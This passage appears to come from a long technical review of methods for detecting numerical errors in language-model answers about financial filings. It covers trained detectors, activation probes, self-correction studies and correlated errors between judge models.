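Some of o3's apparent false alarms may be disagreements about labels. A flag counts as correct only if it has the right error type, and o3's instructions defined numerical errors to include failing to consider the time period, which overlaps with the temporal category. The gap in F1 was much smaller, at 97.5 against 90.3, when the task was only to decide whether a passage contains any error.

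Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, found a similar benefit in Korean financial chatbots. They generated conversations from official documents, then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash introduce errors through minimal edits. For number errors, they told the models to substitute either a plausible value or a conflicting figure from the same context. The latter closely resembles a selection error. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly labelled 44.6% of the hallucinated answers before training and 86.4% after training on about 2,600 examples, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5. The trained model still recognised 97% of the correct answers.

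The best results came from training the model to give a short reason, including the passage in the document that answers the question, before its verdict. Training on the verdict alone raised accuracy on hallucinated answers to only 76.4%. These scores cover every kind of hallucination, so they don't show how much the detection of numerical errors improved.

### Which changes to a number go unnoticed

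A single score for numerical errors can also hide large differences between kinds of error. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered the numbers in real claims from fact-checking sites and asked language models whether the evidence still supported the claims. Earlier work suggested that the models would struggle. Wallace and colleagues found in 2019 that word embeddings represent numbers inconsistently, and Xu and colleagues showed in 2022 that altered numbers often mislead question-answering models.

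The table shows how often four of the models gave the right verdict without any examples in the prompt. In every row but the first, the right verdict is "false".

| Change to a true claim | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (right verdict is "true") | 87% | 84% | 76% | 83% |
| Random number of the same length | 91% | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Wrong approximation ("about 1200" for 1,025) | 88% | 78% | 94% | 95% |
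| Range that excludes the right value | 82% | 80% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong number in words ("fifteen" for 12) | 69% | 59% | 86% | 84% |
| Minus sign added (4% becomes −4%) | 63% | 43% | 33% | 55% |
| Digits hidden behind # signs | 11% | 16% | 20% | 26% |

The models caught most random replacements but did badly when only the sign changed. GPT-5 accepted two thirds of the claims with a false minus sign. There were only 51 such claims, so the exact rates are uncertain, but every model's accuracy fell well below its level on unaltered claims, by 25 percentage points for Llama and 43 for GPT-5. A checker with this weakness could easily accept −8.2% as the change in Apple's expenses.

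Replacing the digits with # signs caused even larger drops, of 56 to 77 points for these four models. That result matters less for catching errors, because a claim with no readable number is arguably incomplete rather than false. The models often treated the # signs as placeholders and judged the rest of the sentence.

Aarnes and Setty tested prompted models rather than trained detectors, but one part of their experiment is relevant to training. When they added an example of each kind of altered claim to the prompt, Qwen became better at spotting planted errors but also more likely to reject correct figures. Its accuracy on false minus signs rose from 43% to 76%, while its accuracy on unaltered true claims fell from 84% to 79%. On true claims that gave a correct range in place of the exact figure, its accuracy fell from 62% to 44%.

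### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

The case for training on planted errors depends on how closely they resemble the mistakes that models actually make. In FRED's example of a temporal error, the inserting model changes the due date of some bonds but not the interest expense of $19.5 million. A model that makes a selection error typically keeps the year in the question but gives another year's amount. In both cases the date and the amount don't match, so a detector might catch both kinds of error. Tan, Huang and Wu didn't test this, because all of their test errors were synthetic too.

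Cho and colleagues compared their planted errors with those of a real financial chatbot. Specialists inspected 434 of its faulty answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. Of these, 22 were wrong numbers, 73 were invented details, and in 65 the chatbot answered although the retrieved documents didn't contain the answer. A developer could match these proportions when planting errors, but would find it harder to know whether each planted mistake is as difficult to spot as a natural one. The chatbot's answers are confidential, so Cho and colleagues couldn't release them as a test.

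How hard inserted errors are to detect can depend on which model inserts them. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 93% of the off-topic answers created by GPT-4o but only 68% of those created by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tended to substitute related information from the same document. For contradictions, the category that includes wrong numbers, the rates were similar, at 86% and 84%. This is mildly reassuring for numerical errors, although both sets were artificial.

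In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) used errors that a model made on its own rather than planted ones. They had GPT-4o mini solve mathematics problems and asked four other models to mark the wrong parts of its solutions. They combined the four sets of marks, giving more weight to the models that agreed best with stronger models, and trained small Qwen models to assign every token a probability of being wrong. Wrong tokens are rare, so the training gives them extra weight. The resulting detector, TokenHD, can point to a single wrong number in a long solution without having to write out any reasoning.

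On wrong solutions to a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter version of TokenHD had an F1 of 64.6 out of 100 for identifying the wrong tokens. The same Qwen model scored 49.5 before training, and OpenAI's o4-mini, a much more expensive checker, scored 71.4. On correct solutions, TokenHD left 98.7% of the tokens unflagged. Although it was trained only on mathematics, it also beat GPT-4.1 on science questions and on FinQA's financial calculations.

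Natural errors have their own labelling problem. GPT-5 and o3 provided the reference labels, and the test included wrong solutions only if those models had marked an error in them. Solutions with a wrong final answer but no marked error were in neither test group, so the score leaves out mistakes too subtle for either model to catch.

TokenHD's results also weaken the claim that a detector works whichever model wrote the answer. It did well on solutions by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Qwen model, but when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them, its F1 fell from 64.6 to 41.4. Min and colleagues then added Gemini's own solutions, along with programming tasks, to the training data. The score on one test of Gemini's code rose from 22.4 to 68.2, but the score on its mathematics rose only to 42.5. A company that changes the model behind its financial assistant would therefore need to retest its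 detector on the new model's mistakes, and more training might not restore its earlier accuracy.

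## The case for reading errors from a model's internal activations

A detector that reads text has access only to the model's words, and a model can write a wrong figure as fluently as the right one. The model's activations, the lists of numbers that the network calculates for every token, contain much more information. Some researchers argue that they contain signs of an error even when the text looks correct and the model gives the same answer every time it is asked.

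Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a wide gap between stated confidence and what a model's activations reveal about errors. On maths problems, wrong solutions got an average confidence rating of 4.55 out of 5, and right ones 4.87. A classifier that used a small Qwen model's activations separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.95.

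### How a probe reads an activation

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces an activation vector for every token. In models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, each vector typically has about 4,000 numbers. Developers train a probe, a small classifier, on these vectors without changing the language model.

A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector **x** by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*, which gives **w**·**x** + *b*. To predict a digit, it rounds the result. To predict whether an answer is right, it converts the result to a probability:

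*m* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + *b*))

A result of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a result of 2 gives 0.88. The weights come from examples of right and wrong answers.

Digits can need a different kind of probe. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, plotted the activations of Google's Gemma 2, in its version with 2 billion parameters, as it added three-digit numbers. In the later layers, the activations for different digits lay roughly in a circle. A linear probe places the digits along a line, so it reads a circle badly. A circular probe uses two sets of weights to place the activation on a plane, and converts its angle θ to a digit:

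θ = atan2(**w₁**·**x**, **w₂**·**x**)

digit = 10θ ÷ 2π

The atan2 function computes a point's angle from its vertical and horizontal positions. If these are 0.59 and −0.81, the angle is 144°, which is two fifths of a full turn, so the digit is 4.

Other models resemble Gemma in this. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) found that three other families of models encode numbers in closely matching wave patterns. Probes designed around those patterns usually recovered more than 90% of the numbers in ordinary sentences.

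### Three-digit sums

Gemma got only about 1% of three-digit additions wrong, and nearly all of its errors affected the hundreds digit. Sun and colleagues therefore trained probes to predict that digit from the activations at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer. They used 800 sums, balanced between right and wrong answers.

In the last few layers, the circular probe predicted the model's output digit with about 92% accuracy, while the linear probe failed. Sun and colleagues then trained new probes to predict the correct digit, and these also reached more than 90%. A probe that copied the model's output would have scored about 50%, because half of the outputs were wrong. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer even when the model wrote a wrong one.

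A flexible probe might do the addition itself instead of reading the model's result, because the activations also contain the two numbers being added. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes on layer 5, early in the network, and recovered the digits of both operands with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes at that depth still couldn't predict the sum, so having the operands was not enough. The later layers must contribute something more, which Sun and colleagues think is partial, noisy information about the result. The test doesn't completely rule out that the probe does the addition, since later layers might only rearrange the operands into a form that is easier to add.

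One version of the error detector compares the digit the model is about to write with the predicted correct digit and flags any disagreement. Another is a single classifier trained on right and wrong answers. Most versions were over 90% accurate, and the best reached about 95%.

That accuracy is less impressive at the model's natural error rate. Suppose the model gets 1% of sums wrong, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect sums. In 10,000 sums, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 errors but also flag 495 correct answers, so only 16% of its flags would be right.

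Sun and colleagues also tested the probes on word problems that need only addition, with each step of the model's reasoning written as an equation. Accuracy was 80% to 90%, and detectors trained only on bare sums did almost as well. When the model could write its reasoning freely, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%. Štefánik and colleagues found a similar weakness in probes that read the value of a number. Probes trained on artificial arithmetic did poorly on ordinary text, while those trained on ordinary text worked on both.

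The model usually could not fix an error even after it was detected. After one detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones, Sun and colleagues told the model that each flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the calculation. The model corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all the right ones unchanged. The other 157 stayed wrong, although a calculator would have corrected them all. Yuan and colleagues had no more success using a probe to choose the best of 12 solutions. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 62% of problems right that way, compared with 75% when they took the most common answer.

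Other evidence suggests that a simple probe can fail even on arithmetic. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on expressions with several operations, such as 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). A linear probe for finding wrong steps had an AUROC of 0.54 on these expressions and 0.56 on word problems, barely better than guessing. This may be because these steps can go wrong in more ways than a single sum can. In one case, the model multiplied before it had finished adding.

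Zhao and colleagues did much better by tracing which internal features influenced each step and classifying the shape of the resulting network of influences. Their AUROC was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on word problems, but a classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on word problems. They also consider the method too computationally intensive for routine checking.

### Confident errors about company filings

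Wang ran the most relevant test for financial figures. The questions came from FinQA and TAT-QA, and each required a model to find one to three values in an excerpt from a filing and calculate a change, ratio or share. For each question, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each wrote out their reasoning and gave a main answer, then answered eight more times. Wang called the main answer confident if all eight additional answers matched it.

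A program graded the answers. It accepted an answer *p* against the reference *g* if, for at least one multiplier *s*,

|*ps* − *g*| ÷ |*g*| ≤ 0.02, where *s* is 1, 100, 0.01, 1,000 or 0.001.

For the rise in Apple's operating expenses, the reference might be 0.0815 and the model's answer 8.2. Multiplying the answer by 0.01 gives 0.082, which is within 2% of the reference, so the answer passes. An answer of −8.2 fails because every multiplier is positive. On FinQA, 58% to 61% of the accepted answers needed a multiplier, mostly because the reference was a decimal and the model answered in per cent. A few accepted answers needed less certain conversions, such as thousands to millions, but counting those as errors didn't change Wang's conclusions.

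Between 15% and 23% of the confident FinQA answers were wrong, depending on the model, and sampling can't reveal such errors. Wang compared a linear probe with two kinds of output signal, P(True) and the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The probe used the average activation over the whole answer, at a layer two thirds of the way through the network. These are the AUROCs on confident FinQA answers:

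| Model | Confident share of answers | Confident wrong answers | Best output signal | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 1,137 | 0.615 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 329 | 0.550 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 861 | 0.624 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

On TAT-QA, the probe scored 0.68 to 0.71 and the best output signal scored 0.59 to 0.63. Each model had at most 74 confident wrong answers, and for two of the three models the difference could be due to chance.

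Surprisingly, the probe in the "probe before the answer" column did nearly as well as the probe on the finished answer, even though it used the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It probably detected questions that the model tends to get wrong, since no error had happened yet. That is useful for deciding what to review, but not for choosing between two answers to the same question.

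Other studies suggest that probes detect more than difficulty. Yuan and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem and found that, for most models, wrong solutions got higher error scores than right solutions to the same problem. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, early in the reasoning, activations added little to a prediction that already accounted for question difficulty, but could still separate two answers to the same question.

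### Which errors the probe finds

Wang also measured how well the probe separated each type of confident error from confident correct answers. The table compares the probe with a classifier trained on all the output signals together, and gives the range of results across models.

| Type of error | Share of confident errors | Probe | Output signals combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
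| Selection | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Sign | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Scale (two models) | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Abstention (two models) | 4–10% | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.96 |

Both methods easily find abstentions, which here are answers such as "the filing does not provide this figure" to questions that have an answer. The probe's advantage is largest for computation and sign errors, such as 7.5% and −8.2% in the Apple example. For computation errors, the output signals perform close to chance.

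The result for scale errors covers few cases and leaves out the most common confusion between ratios and percentages, because the grader accepts answers that are off by a factor of 100.

### What a reviewer would gain

With an AUROC of 0.77, the probe is not accurate enough to approve figures automatically, but it can help a reviewer decide where to look first. A reviewer who checked the 20% of Qwen's FinQA answers that the probe ranked most suspicious would see 45% of all the errors. They would see 38% if they chose the same number of answers using the combined output signals, 37% using P(True) and 20% at random.

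Qwen got about 30% of the questions wrong, so even a perfect ranking could put only about two thirds of the errors in the top 20%. If the reviewer corrected every error they saw, about 21% of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong, which is better than 30% but far too many for a valuation model.

The gain also depends on the model. For Gemma, the probe found 44% of errors and the combined output signals found 38%. For Llama, both found 38%. Llama was much less likely to give the same answer every time, so its output already revealed more of its errors.

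Running the probe takes very little extra compute. The model calculates its activations anyway, and the probe then multiplies two lists of about 4,000 numbers once per answer. P(True) requires the model to process the question, the filing and the answer again.

### How much of the signal is in the text

Wang trained the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, and the probe still had an AUROC of 0.625. Even random weights turn different text into different activations, so a probe can detect surface features of the text that correlate with errors. The fair baseline for Wang's probes is therefore about 0.63, and the Llama probe's 0.701 is only modestly better. The comparison is rough because the random copy was tested on a smaller pilot set.

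A classifier that reads the text might do as well. Wang didn't test one, but *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) did, on hard maths problems. It used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in reasoning mode, which Wang had switched off. A classifier with eleven text features, such as how often the model backtracked and where the final answer appeared, had an AUROC of 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger. The probe scored 0.81 on both. The difference was real, but smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had decided in advance would count as meaningful.

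Yuan and colleagues found a much larger gap between the probe (0.79) and a text classifier (0.59), but their text classifier used word frequencies from only the first step of each solution. A probe's apparent advantage depends heavily on the quality of the text classifier it is compared with.

Subhnil and colleagues also looked at how each solution went wrong by restarting the model from various points in its reasoning and counting how often it still reached the right answer. In some wrong solutions, a single step, such as one that introduced a sign error, left the model almost no chance of success. With a cutoff of 0.5 on the predicted probability of being right, the probe on the larger model passed 81% of these solutions and 47% of the wrong solutions from which the model could still have recovered. A higher cutoff would catch more of both but would also flag more correct solutions.

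No single probe located the decisive error better than a simple rule that guessed its position from the length of the solution. The rule could do this because decisive errors usually came late. A reviewer who gets a warning from such a probe would know that the answer is suspect, but would still have to search for the faulty step.

### New tasks need new probes

A probe trained on one of Wang's two datasets and tested on the other lost 0.07 to 0.16 in AUROC. It usually did worse than the output signals, which need no training. Both datasets ask for calculations from company filings, so a probe that a bank trains on one set of questions may not work on another, even a similar one.

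A probe trained on one task can work on a similar one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Probes trained on either school word problems or harder competition-style problems lost at most 0.04 when applied to the other. Transfer from logic puzzles to maths was inconsistent, with a loss of 0.10 on one maths set and none on another.

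Training a probe on general knowledge is a poor substitute for training it on arithmetic. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before a model answers, whether its answer will be correct. The probes worked on other factual questions and on bare sums such as 5 plus 2, but they did little better than chance on arithmetic word problems, even with a 70-billion-parameter model.

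A developer therefore needs answers labelled right or wrong for each task and each model. For calculations with known answers, a grading program can produce the labels with little effort.

### Results on larger models

Wang's models are small by current standards. Evidence from larger models is encouraging, but it comes from math problems, which don't require the model to find the right line in a filing.

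In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes mainly to spot invented names, dates and citations. They also tested the probes on maths problems, which were not in the training data. On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. At a cutoff that flagged 10% of right answers, the probe caught 69% of wrong ones. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, both methods scored about 0.85. Zhang and colleagues reported an AUROC above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on hard competition problems.

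The highest figure, Yuan and colleagues' 0.977 for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, is the least convincing. It comes from cross-validation on only 100 problems, with no separate test set. For their smallest model, the same procedure gave 0.918, but a separate test gave 0.724. The 72-billion model also got just 33% of the problems right, while the 3-billion model got 53%. Such a low score may mean that many answers were cut off or misread by the grader, and those failures could be easier for a probe to detect than mistakes in reasoning.

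### A small model standing in for a closed one

Probes need access to a model's activations, which companies that sell models over the internet generally don't give customers. The companies could run Wang's probe themselves, and Wang notes that probes already screen live traffic for safety.

Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, propose a way round this. They give the source and the closed model's answer to a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, and measure its activations as it reads them. This resembles the second-model probe that helped to find self-consistent errors, but it uses none of the first model's activations. It works from two kinds of score:

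- The external context score measures how closely a sentence in the answer matches the part of the source that the small model attends to most. It is the cosine similarity between their embeddings, calculated for each of the model's 448 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text.
- The parametric knowledge score measures how much each of the 28 feed-forward layers, where models are thought to store much of what they learned in training, changes the model's prediction of the next token.

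A classifier uses these scores to judge each sentence, and flags the whole answer if it flags any sentence. The theory is that a model gives an unsupported answer when it relies too little on the source and too much on memory.

The test used FinQA answers by GPT-4.1 mini, a closed model from OpenAI. InterpDetect caught 94% of the hallucinated answers, but only 63% of its flags were right. Given the same answers, GPT-5 caught 66%, and 92% of its flags were right. Their F1 scores were almost the same, at 75 for InterpDetect and 77 for GPT-5. But for every 83 hallucinated answers, InterpDetect would catch 78 and raise 46 false alarms, while GPT-5 would catch 55 and raise 5.

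The high recall is promising for a first screen, but the labels make it less convincing. LettuceDetect, the span detector, produced the labels, and Tan, Huang and colleagues kept an answer if at least one of two language models agreed with its label. Nobody recalculated the figures, so the classifier may have learned to predict what other detectors would flag, including their mistakes. The results also don't separate numerical errors from other kinds.

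The theory fits invented figures better than miscalculated ones. A model that wrongly divides the rise in Apple's expenses by the 2025 total uses the source as heavily as one that divides by the 2024 total. The context score relies on embeddings, which may barely change when one number replaces another. InterpDetect is also slow for a method based on such a small model, averaging 42 seconds per answer on a cloud graphics processor.

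Obeso and colleagues provide better evidence that one model's activations can be used to detect errors in another model's text. Their probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when applied to text from a different model, though these probes also slightly modified the model whose activations they read. They worked less well on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller model lacked the knowledge to verify it. Checking a figure calculated from a filing requires less outside knowledge, but the smaller model still has to do the division correctly, or at least carry some trace of the right result in its activations.

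## The case for asking a model to check the numbers

Probes need access to a model's activations and labelled mistakes. A simpler method, open to anyone with a chatbot, is to paste in an answer and ask whether the figures are right. Supporters argue that checking a figure is often easier than producing it. To calculate the rise in Apple's operating expenses, a model has to find two totals in a long filing, choose a formula and divide. To check an answer of 8.15%, it only has to multiply the earlier total, 57,467, by 1.0815 and see that the result is about 62,151, the later total.

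This advantage is smaller for other mistakes than for arithmetic errors. Multiplying back can't confirm that 57,467 is the total for the right year. To confirm that, the checker has to search the filing again, which is the step the first model may have got wrong.

### Rereading, solving again and judging

"Check the numbers" can mean several procedures, and they fail in different ways.

- In rereading, the model looks over a finished answer and decides whether each step holds. P(True) is a one-word version of this. To reject the answer of 7.5%, the model has to notice the wrong denominator, since the division itself is correct.
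- In solving again, the model answers the question afresh without seeing the old answer, and the user compares the two. Different results prove that at least one is wrong. But a confident error will simply come up again.
- In judging, a different model receives the question, the source and the answer. It may reread or solve again, and the hope is that it makes different mistakes from the first model.

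Early tests of rereading went badly. Huang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that language models could not yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models could often fix a mistake once someone pointed to it, but had trouble finding it. A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarises it, found no convincing success with feedback from prompted models, except on tasks unusually suited to it. Those results describe models that answered without reasoning at length first, and they no longer hold in general. But they prompted two useful investigations of why rereading fails.

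### Matching digits instead of checking sums

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied the internal workings of four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, as they checked simple sums. Each test text contained a problem, a worked solution and the start of a verdict, which the model had to complete with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". A correct solution might say that 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples. The researchers planted an error either in the sum (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples) or in the conclusion (5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples).

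Most of the models did well until the same wrong number appeared in both the calculation and the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples." The table shows how often each model both rejected the wrong solution and accepted the matching correct one.

| Model | Error in the sum only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math, 1.5 billion | 99% | 3% |
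| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3 Mini, 3.8 billion | 90% | 41% |

Ignorance doesn't explain this, because all four models completed the sums correctly every time when asked for the result. To find out which components produced the verdicts, Bertolazzi and colleagues used a form of activation patching, which works like swapping parts between two machines to see which one causes a fault:

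1. Run the model on a text with an error that it detects, and save its activations.
2. Run it on a matching text without the error, which it calls valid.
3. Run it on the correct text again, but replace one component's activations with the saved ones. If the verdict moves towards "invalid", that component helps to detect the error.

Repeating this for every component would take too long, so the researchers used an approximation that estimates all the effects from a few runs. Less than 0.1% of the connections in each model were enough to reproduce its verdicts.

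Some of the important components were attention heads that compare the two written numbers digit by digit, which the researchers call consistency heads. If one number is 13 and the other is 16, such a head links the two 1s but not the 3 and the 6. If the error is repeated, so that both numbers are 16, it links both pairs of digits, as it does for a correct solution. To test whether these heads affect the verdict, the researchers gave the model a repeated error but substituted the heads' attention patterns from a text where only the sum was wrong. Detection improved greatly in all four models. The researchers had to amplify the substituted patterns about threefold, so the experiment shows that the heads can control the verdict, but not that they do so alone.

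The models also seem to do the comparison too early. In most of them, the digit-matching happened in the middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only from the later ones. Phi-3 Mini was the exception. Its middle layers already contained some information about the correct sum, and it was also the best at catching repeated errors.

If timing is the problem, moving the correct sum to an earlier layer should help. Bertolazzi and colleagues took the general Qwen model's activations from layer 22, at the first digit of the written sum, and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. The model's accuracy on repeated errors had been 12%, and it improved by "around 81%". They presumably mean percentage points, since they describe the gap as effectively closed. Llama's gain was modest.

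These were tiny models adding single digits, and they had to give a verdict immediately. A model that can first write "5 + 8 = 13" puts the correct sum into the text, where even a digit-matching head can compare it with 16. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust quick rereading and to make the checker show its own calculation. Quick rereading is risky for financial answers because they often repeat a figure. If a report gives 7.5% in the working and again in the summary, the match isn't evidence that 7.5% is right.

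### Whose mistake it appears to be

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct errors because they can't or because they don't try. The test puts the same wrong text in one of two places. In one version it is part of the user's message. In the other it is the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. The blind spot is

1 − (share corrected as the model's own error) ÷ (share corrected as the user's error).

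Here, correcting an error means reaching the right final answer. If a model corrects both versions equally often, the blind spot is 0. If it never corrects the error in its own reply but sometimes corrects the user's, the blind spot is 1, or 100%.

There are three sets of errors: trivial ones such as "1 + 1 is 3", errors planted in school word problems, and errors that language models made on harder maths. Across 14 open models without a reasoning mode, or with it switched off, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Most closed models don't let users write the start of a reply, but two Claude models from Anthropic did:

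| Model | Errors | Corrected as user's | Corrected as own | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trivial | 82% | 69% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word problems | 88% | 33% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Harder maths | 38% | 8% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial | 100% | 43% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Word problems | 97% | 66% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Harder maths | 88% | 58% | 34% |

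The averages are 52.5% for Haiku and 41.4% for Sonnet. Both models are now well behind the newest ones.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3%. On word problems, they corrected 18% of the errors in their own replies without "Wait" and 80% with it. On harder maths, the share rose from 20% to 50%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models were evidently able to correct many of these errors but didn't without an added word. The test contains only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

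Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several widely used collections of example answers, the typical answer contains no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced a small Llama model's blind spot by 76%, even though almost none of the examples were about maths.

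Pasting every answer into a new conversation, so that the model treats it as someone else's work, would likely bring a much smaller benefit than 64.5%, though it takes little effort. Tsui also showed three small models their own naturally occurring mistakes as if they came from the user, and the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A model's natural errors are often on questions it can't answer, whereas planted errors are ones it might never have made.

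### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and Tsui found that their blind spot was small and sometimes negative. The effect of reasoning is clearest in Qwen3 models, which let users switch it on or off. The 32-billion-parameter version corrected an average of 4.5% of the errors in its own replies with reasoning off and 89.4% with it on. The claim that language models can't correct their own reasoning is therefore out of date, at least for maths problems of this kind.

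The timing of a correction seems to matter. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) distinguishes checks made during the working from checks made after the model has reached an answer. Checks during the working were about three times as common (19 per solution, against 6), and the steps they rewrote were more likely to be right than the originals. Earlier studies had found that most checks of a finished answer, the kind a user requests by asking "are you sure?", restate the answer whether or not it is correct.

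Reasoning also helps models find errors in other people's documents. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted more than 4,000 errors in 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese. Some were simple, such as an impossible date. Others needed reasoning across the document, such as a claim of 10.9% growth above a table that gives 5.7%. To score, a checker had to find the sentence and name the type of error. These are the F1 scores, out of 100:

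| Checker | All errors | Errors that need reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 17 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 40 | 28 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 27 | 17 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 43 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 38 |
| Human reviewers | 64 | 58 |

Reasoning tripled the smaller model's score on the hardest category. People still did best, although they too missed more than half of the errors that needed reasoning. GPT-4o's lead over the Qwen models is hard to interpret because GPT-4o generated the planted errors and helped to select them. It was also the strongest model tested and is now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

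Newer models have been tested on reviewing their own work, though not on arithmetic. *SIRIS* (2026) had 13 models review their own choices about whether flaws in a simulator undermined a research recommendation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices but changed 10 right ones to wrong. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 to wrong, a net gain of only two. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten AI agents working at the command line checked their work more than 99% of the time. When a check indicated an error, there was one in 93% of cases, but many wrong solutions passed, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors they found.

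Training can improve a model's ability to check solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to verify solutions became much more accurate at judging both their own work and other models'.

### Correct arithmetic, false alarms

Strong models can also fail by reporting errors that aren't there. In FinVerBench, nine runs flagged nearly all the clean accounts, including runs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 that flagged every one. The older Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 planted errors and flagged none of the 43 clean sets of accounts.

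Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for 41 false alarms and found that in 39 of them the model had noticed a real but harmless discrepancy. The simplified accounts left out some lines. For Cisco, the model added cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The missing $16.8 billion was in current assets that the statement didn't list. The instructions probably contributed, because they listed sums for the models to test but didn't mention that lines might be missing. A better prompt might therefore reduce the false alarms, but Panda didn't compare prompts across models.

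Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score was partly due to how the planted errors were formatted. An error of 0.5% could turn 532 into 534.66 in a statement that otherwise used whole millions, and the model sometimes cited the odd decimals as evidence. After Panda rounded the planted figures, the model caught 79% of the errors, still without a false alarm. That is a good result, and it is more relevant than the perfect score because a wrong figure in a real answer will usually have the right format.

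A judge can also be too lenient, as Hall and colleagues' was with answers about filings.

### When two models make the same mistake

The argument for using a second model is that two independent checkers rarely fail together. If one accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both should accept only 0.5%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this example to show how much depends on the word "independent". If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

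*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% |
| 0.69 (the most these error rates allow) | 5.0% |

In the bottom row, the less accurate model accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so consulting it exposes none of the better model's errors. The middle row is closest to what Gorbett and colleagues observed. They asked 15 open models to judge fixed claims, and the correlation between two models' answers averaged 0.25 after they adjusted for a general tendency to say yes. At that correlation, the second model in the example would expose 57% of the better model's errors, compared with 90% if the two models were independent.

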